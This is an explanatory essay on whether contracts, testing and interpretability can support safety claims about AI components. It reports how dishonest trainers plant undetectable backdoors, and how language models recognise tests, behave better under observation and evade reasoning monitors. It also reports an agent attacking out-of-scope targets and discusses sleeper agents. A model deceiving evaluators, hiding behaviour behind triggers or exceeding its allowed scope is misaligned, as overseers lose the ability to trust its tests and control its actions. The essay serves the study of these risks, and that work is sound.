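| Version | Name of the model | Release date and relevant software versions |
| Duties of the integrator | Occasional advice | Tools and instructions needed to integrate the model |

The Act also requires, more broadly, that the documentation give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Most free and open-source models are exempt. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds a standard form. Providers that sign the code promise to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. That promise may be more useful to an integrator than the list in Annex XII, because a provider could complete the list without stating any error rates.

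An integrator needs more than test scores to estimate how often its product will fail. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports that the model resisted 71% of prompt injections while operating a computer, and 89% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A company building an email assistant can't calculate a failure rate from these scores because it doesn't know how often attackers will target its users or how well its own safeguards will work.

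In such a product, whoever writes the software that compacts the text also needs to know which rules the model tends to drop. A second agent that checks the work is useful only if it doesn't fail on the same tasks as the first. The developer can't fully predict these failures, because they depend on the product, but could publish the tests that a customer should run.

### Are strict checks enough?

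Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue for strict checks. In their system, an agent must supply a mathematical proof with every tool call, showing that the call keeps the contract whatever the tool returns. A small program checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof is wrong, so the guarantee covers hostile agents as well as careless ones. The agent has to find the proof, which can be difficult, but the program can check it easily.

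In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to someone else, the program blocks the call without having to recognise the email as fraudulent.

The proofs rely on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a booking service charges a fee that its description leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget even though its proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues also concede that enforcement can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong. They cite a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, which compares the problem to contracts between people. Nobody can foresee every situation, so written contracts have gaps, which courts and shared customs help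 to fill.

The travel contract has such gaps. It doesn't specify where the hotels must be, so the agent could book each night in a different country. It also can't define which hotels suit the family, so the two sides agree to treat a language model's rating of each hotel as the truth. The proof then shows only that the rating is at least 7, and a hotel with that rating may still not suit the family.

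The objection that open-ended tasks can't be adequately specified is therefore right about the quality of the trip, but it is a much weaker argument against limiting the agent's actions. Although the family can't define a good holiday, it can say exactly who may receive the passport, and a program can enforce that rule for any holiday.

Strict checks work best when the serious harms all require a tool call and someone can list them in advance. They offer little protection when the harm is in the text itself, as with wrong medical advice or a faulty design that an engineer goes on to build. For those uses, most of the evidence that the system is safe has to come from testing the model's answers.

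## When tests mislead, and what looking inside can add

Any guarantee from testing depends on the component behaving in use as it did under test. This is a safe assumption for a voltage regulator, which responds to voltage and temperature the same way on a test bench as in a machine. For a neural network, it can fail even after many independent tests in realistic conditions. Someone may choose inputs that cause failures, the network may have behaviour that only a rare trigger activates, and a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

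### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Suppose a network that screens payments for fraud makes a serious mistake on one payment in a million, and its label correctly gives this rate. A fraudster who can try 3 million variations on a copy of the network has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through. The fraudster can then send that same payment every day, and the network will let it through each time.

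Many classifiers have *adversarial examples*, inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but get a different answer. Someone who has the network's weights can often calculate which changes to make instead of guessing, so a tested failure rate does not guarantee how the network will perform under attack. The label needs either a proof that covers every input an attacker could send, or an assumption that nobody hostile controls the inputs, which the integrator then has to enforce.

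### Behaviour hidden until a trigger

A *backdoor* is behaviour that a trainer hides in a network and can switch on with a special input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network on applications that the company has not seen, and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the network approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

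Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box test will find it. Even a tester who can query both the original network and the altered one has almost no chance of finding an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures in a reasonable time, an assumption much of internet security also relies on.

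The paper proves a stronger result for two simple kinds of network. Even someone with all the weights and training data of one of these networks can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard to solve, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

Backdoors also limit what network verifiers can do. If someone found an undetectable backdoor for a training method that always produced networks without adversarial examples, they could alter those networks so that every input had an adversarial example. No efficient program could tell the altered networks from the robust ones. A verifier that searched every possibility could, but it might take far too long.

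The theorem describes what a dishonest trainer could do, so it gives no reason to suspect a network from an honest one. A customer's best protection is therefore to know how the network was trained. The trainer can prove that it followed an agreed procedure, including the random choices, but this is much harder to arrange if the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise. Other defences are weaker, since further training does not remove some of these backdoors, and adding random noise to the inputs helps only if the customer knows roughly how much a triggering input differs from an ordinary one.

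Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models enter through mislabelled training examples, and these can't be hidden so well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that an attacker who installs such a trigger has to teach it to the network. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too, so any trigger too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

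However, the defender needs access to the weights and many inputs that trigger the backdoor. A customer testing a new model has no such inputs, so Kaneko's result is more useful for investigating an incident than for preventing one.

### Models that recognise a test

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic's 2025 model told an automated tester that it thought it was being tested. The model made similar remarks about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception in tests. More recently, Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show how fast the problem is growing.

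If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate depends partly on how many tests it recognises. Suppose the measured rate is 0.6%. If the model recognises 41% of the tests, its failure rate in the other 59% is 0.6 / 0.59, or about 1%. If it recognises 90%, the rate in the rest is 6%. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever the model does in use.

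Testers can't easily measure the share of tests that a model recognises. They mostly rely on what it writes in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it produces before it answers, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The chain of thought is also becoming less reliable as evidence. The Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning.

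OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that equal scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. This is plausible, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell, because they could come from a model that behaves equally well everywhere or from one that behaves worse in use and recognises more tests.

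Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also says in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do.

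Tests can still reveal faults. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated security tasks and checked whether it would attack targets that were out of scope. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that fails this often has a real problem, whether or not it recognised some of the tests. The rate fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not listed was out of scope, so a more exact contract was part of the remedy.

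Good results are more convincing if the test resembles real work. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios are. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a contract that guarantees its good behaviour rests on a hidden assumption that is false in ordinary use.

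### Does a safe system need understandable parts?

If testing a network can give misleading results, engineers could try to study how it works inside. Researchers disagree about how much this would improve safety, and about whether understanding the network's parts is enough.

One argument against relying on knowledge of a network's parts is that someone can know every part and how the parts connect, but still be unable to explain the network's behavior. An engineer can understand transistors, how they form a processor, how a compiler translates Python into instructions for it, and how a training program adjusts weights, and still not know why the trained network mistakes a particular dog for a wolf. Assigning thousands of researchers to explain one small piece each could therefore leave the hardest problem unsolved, which is how the pieces work together. Oversight has the same difficulty,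 since someone could check every logic gate in a computer, find them all working, and not notice that the program is stealing passwords.

The usual reply is that engineers choose structures that stay understandable as a system grows. This is why people can maintain the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and a chip factory, which has billions of components. Sceptics answer that even experts understand such systems only in outline, which is too little for a firm guarantee. The examples do show that large systems can be understandable. But ordinary training rewards only good outputs, so nothing pushes a network towards an understandable structure, and an equally capable system without one may be much easier to build.

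Contracts avoid much of this dispute because they carry over a stated property without requiring anyone to understand the component. If ten purchasing agents can each spend at most €500 a day, together they can spend at most €5,000 a day, however they make their decisions.

The argument about parts and wholes still applies to properties that nobody has stated exactly, such as "each agent orders a sensible amount." If ten agents notice the same shortage and each sensibly orders enough to end it, the warehouse receives ten times what it needs. This is Leveson's objection to component-based safety, and the remedy is the same. Someone has to write a constraint for the whole warehouse.

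It is also unclear whether trained networks have distinct parts. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an online essay, argues that they must contain specialised modules, which need a consistent format for exchanging information. Anyone who decoded that format could read many messages at once, and perhaps write contracts for the modules. A commenter who had spent years reading the code of the MySQL database doubted this, because one of its central functions is over 1,500 lines long, refers to hundreds of variables and works well without clear boundaries. Another commenter replied that comments in the code divide even this function into five phases. The disagreement is hard to resolve without an agreed definition of a module.

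#### Designing and searching

Another argument for understanding neural networks compares training with the way people design software. A programmer divides a program into parts and gives each one a simple, accurate description, so that others can use it without reading the code. Training searches possible networks for one that scores well, whether or not people can describe it. On this view, tests are enough for simple products, but trusting a complicated one requires an account of how its parts work. Aviation authorities, for example, examine descriptions of an aircraft's subsystems as well as test flights.

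The developer of a neural network that sorts lists of numbers can generate unlimited test cases with known answers, but any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number. Nobody can be sure what the network does beyond these. By contrast, a programmer can see why a short conventional program sorts every list correctly.

Critics answer that people came to trust many useful things by testing them. People bred crops for thousands of years and used a smallpox vaccine before they had a clear concept of a virus. The critics would also choose a network that has sorted millions of lists correctly over a person sorting by hand, as long as the lists in use resemble those in the tests. If a single wrong answer could kill someone, they would rather change the system than require one part to be perfect.

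In the sorting example, a contract can require the output to be in order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A few lines of code can check every output and reject wrong ones. If the system can cope with a rejected answer, it is then safe from sorting errors even if the network is opaque and untested. This is of little use for sorting, which ordinary software does well, but it helps with tasks whose answers are hard to find and easy to check, such as making an exam timetable without clashes.

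No such check exists for the output "there is no pedestrian in this image". The critics are right about such a network if it is used only under the conditions it was tested in and the system can tolerate its measured error rate. Outside those conditions, or when an attacker chooses the images, test results give little reason for confidence, and an explanation of how the network works could be valuable.

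In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) makes the strongest claim against needing to know how a model works internally. Shen treats trust as confidence that a model will fulfil a particular contract, and argues that being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether it will. Doctors rely on heart monitors without knowing how they work, and a theory of how a drug works doesn't replace a clinical trial.

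The claim that black-box testing is sufficient holds in principle, since someone with unlimited time could try every input. Undetectable backdoors show that it can fail for anyone with limited time, and evaluation awareness weakens it too. Shen notes that a model gives the same output when given exactly the same input and random numbers, so a tester could replay a real conversation and get the same output. But an agent's next input depends on its last action, and a tester can't reproduce every real-world response to those actions. Shen accepts that black-box testing can take enormous effort, and that looking inside the model may require less data and may help when the contract is vague.

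*Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* warns against relying on a network that only imitates human values, even if it passes many tests. In the comments, one reader distinguishes black boxes that people have good reason to think will behave well from those they can hardly reason about at all. This distinction is more useful than asking whether a component is opaque. The reason for expecting good behavior can be a proof about the component's outputs, a monitor that checks them or knowledge of its internals, and each supports a different part of a label.

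### What internal knowledge can contribute

Knowing how a network works can justify a claim about inputs that nobody has tested. Shen gives the example of a network designed so that the order of its inputs does not affect its output. If such a network receives ten radar detections, a developer can infer from the design that it gives the same output for all 3,628,800 possible orders, apart from rounding differences.

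Internal analysis can also suggest which tests to run. Shen describes an analysis showing that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. The developer can then test pictures of spoons without sauce and sauce without spoons, which may be rare in a random sample. The analysis doesn't have to be completely right to be useful, because the new tests will show whether the classifier does rely on spoons.

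Unusual activity inside a network can serve as a warning during use, as with the monitor on the runway network's internal values. OpenAI is studying whether monitoring its models' internal activity could help make up for less reliable chains of thought.

Anthropic has used internal activity to study evaluation awareness. Its researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and these patterns grew stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. An ordinary black-box test could not have separated these effects so directly. The result is only an estimate of how the model behaves in use, because suppressing the patterns may leave some recognition of being tested in place or change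 other behaviour.

### Shorter proofs

*Mechanistic interpretability* means trying to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, what procedure it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

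There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Gross and colleagues examined the networks to look for a proof shorter than trying every input. Each network gives every number in the input a weight, which is about 3.4 times larger for each increase of 1 in the number, and then mostly copies the number with the most weight. If the input is 60, 12, 57 and 3, the 60 gets about 98% of the weight. If the input is 60, 59, 59 and 59, the 60 gets only about 53%, so a proof for such cases has to account carefully for every other influence on the output.

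This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. If a network is right for certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right for the inputs that combine them. That leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases. More approximations shorten the proof further but weaken the guarantee.

| Proof | Calculation steps | Accuracy it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
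| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is the most attractive because it takes about 4 million times fewer steps than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The reduction in steps would be larger for longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there are over a billion billion possible inputs, but the second proof needs only about six times as many steps as it does with four.

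The 70.2% figure shows the result of an incomplete explanation. A proof has to assume the worst about anything left unexplained, so small unexplained effects can remove much of the guarantee. In one variant, the guaranteed accuracy for the same networks fell to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of such effects as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

#### From 2024 to 2026

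Follow-up papers used proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined small networks that combine mathematical operations, such as rotations of a solid, and found that a fuller explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network. The method is useful because a persuasive explanation can be wrong, but if it leaves out something important, it will usually give a loose guarantee.

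*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates more of the work by using network verifiers to find a *circuit*, a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The verifier proves that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs, whereas methods without a verifier usually check agreement only on examples. The experiments used image networks, and each proof applies only to its own region.

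*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. A *crosscoder* is a second network that describes the activity in many layers as a combination of shared features. The paper shows how to turn this description into a proof, but its errors build up from layer to layer:

error bound after this layer = K × error bound after the previous layer + new error

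Here K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify an error. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.07 after three layers and about 10 after ten. The real error may be tiny because many errors cancel out, but the bound has to hold even if they don't. The method gave a meaningful bound for single layers of a small model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. The paper also reports early signs that interactions between features could help detect *sleeper agents*, models that misbehave only after a trigger.

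Another approach gives up the worst-case guarantee and calculates what usually happens. For example, if a neuron outputs max(0, z) and z follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A formula gives this immediately, while random sampling needs about 3,400 values to get within about 0.01. The chance that z exceeds 5 is about one in 3.5 million, so sampling would take millions of values to produce even one case.

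*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends such formulas through several layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates were in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and the advantage grew for rarer events. This could eventually help estimate failure rates too low to measure by testing. So far the networks have random, untrained weights. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is available for a board game or a simulator but not for a real street.

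### How far an explanation supports a safety claim

Current explanations of large networks are too incomplete to support a guarantee by themselves. Even in the children's-story model, the crosscoder's description preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's. The parts it misses could produce dangerous behaviour.

Researchers may also find several explanations for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether such explanations are unique, and notes that researchers in the field assume that a simpler procedure can explain what a network does and that a small part of the network carries out that procedure. If two explanations fit all the known examples but disagree about fog, neither is good evidence about fog. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues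 also list the problem that a common tool for finding features can give different results when retrained from another random start.

Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They think it could improve knowledge and control of models, but say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the critical failures that behavioural tests miss. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one of many methods, to be used alongside behavioural tests.

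An internal finding can still go on a label if the entry states the version of the network, the inputs on which the explanation held, and how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Someone has to check the finding again after retraining, as with a test score. If the finding is a fault, such as a detector's reliance on snow, the integrator has a strong reason to narrow the operating range. A search that found no fault is much weaker evidence, because it covered only what the researchers could explain, and a dishonest trainer may have hidden something that no efficient search would find.
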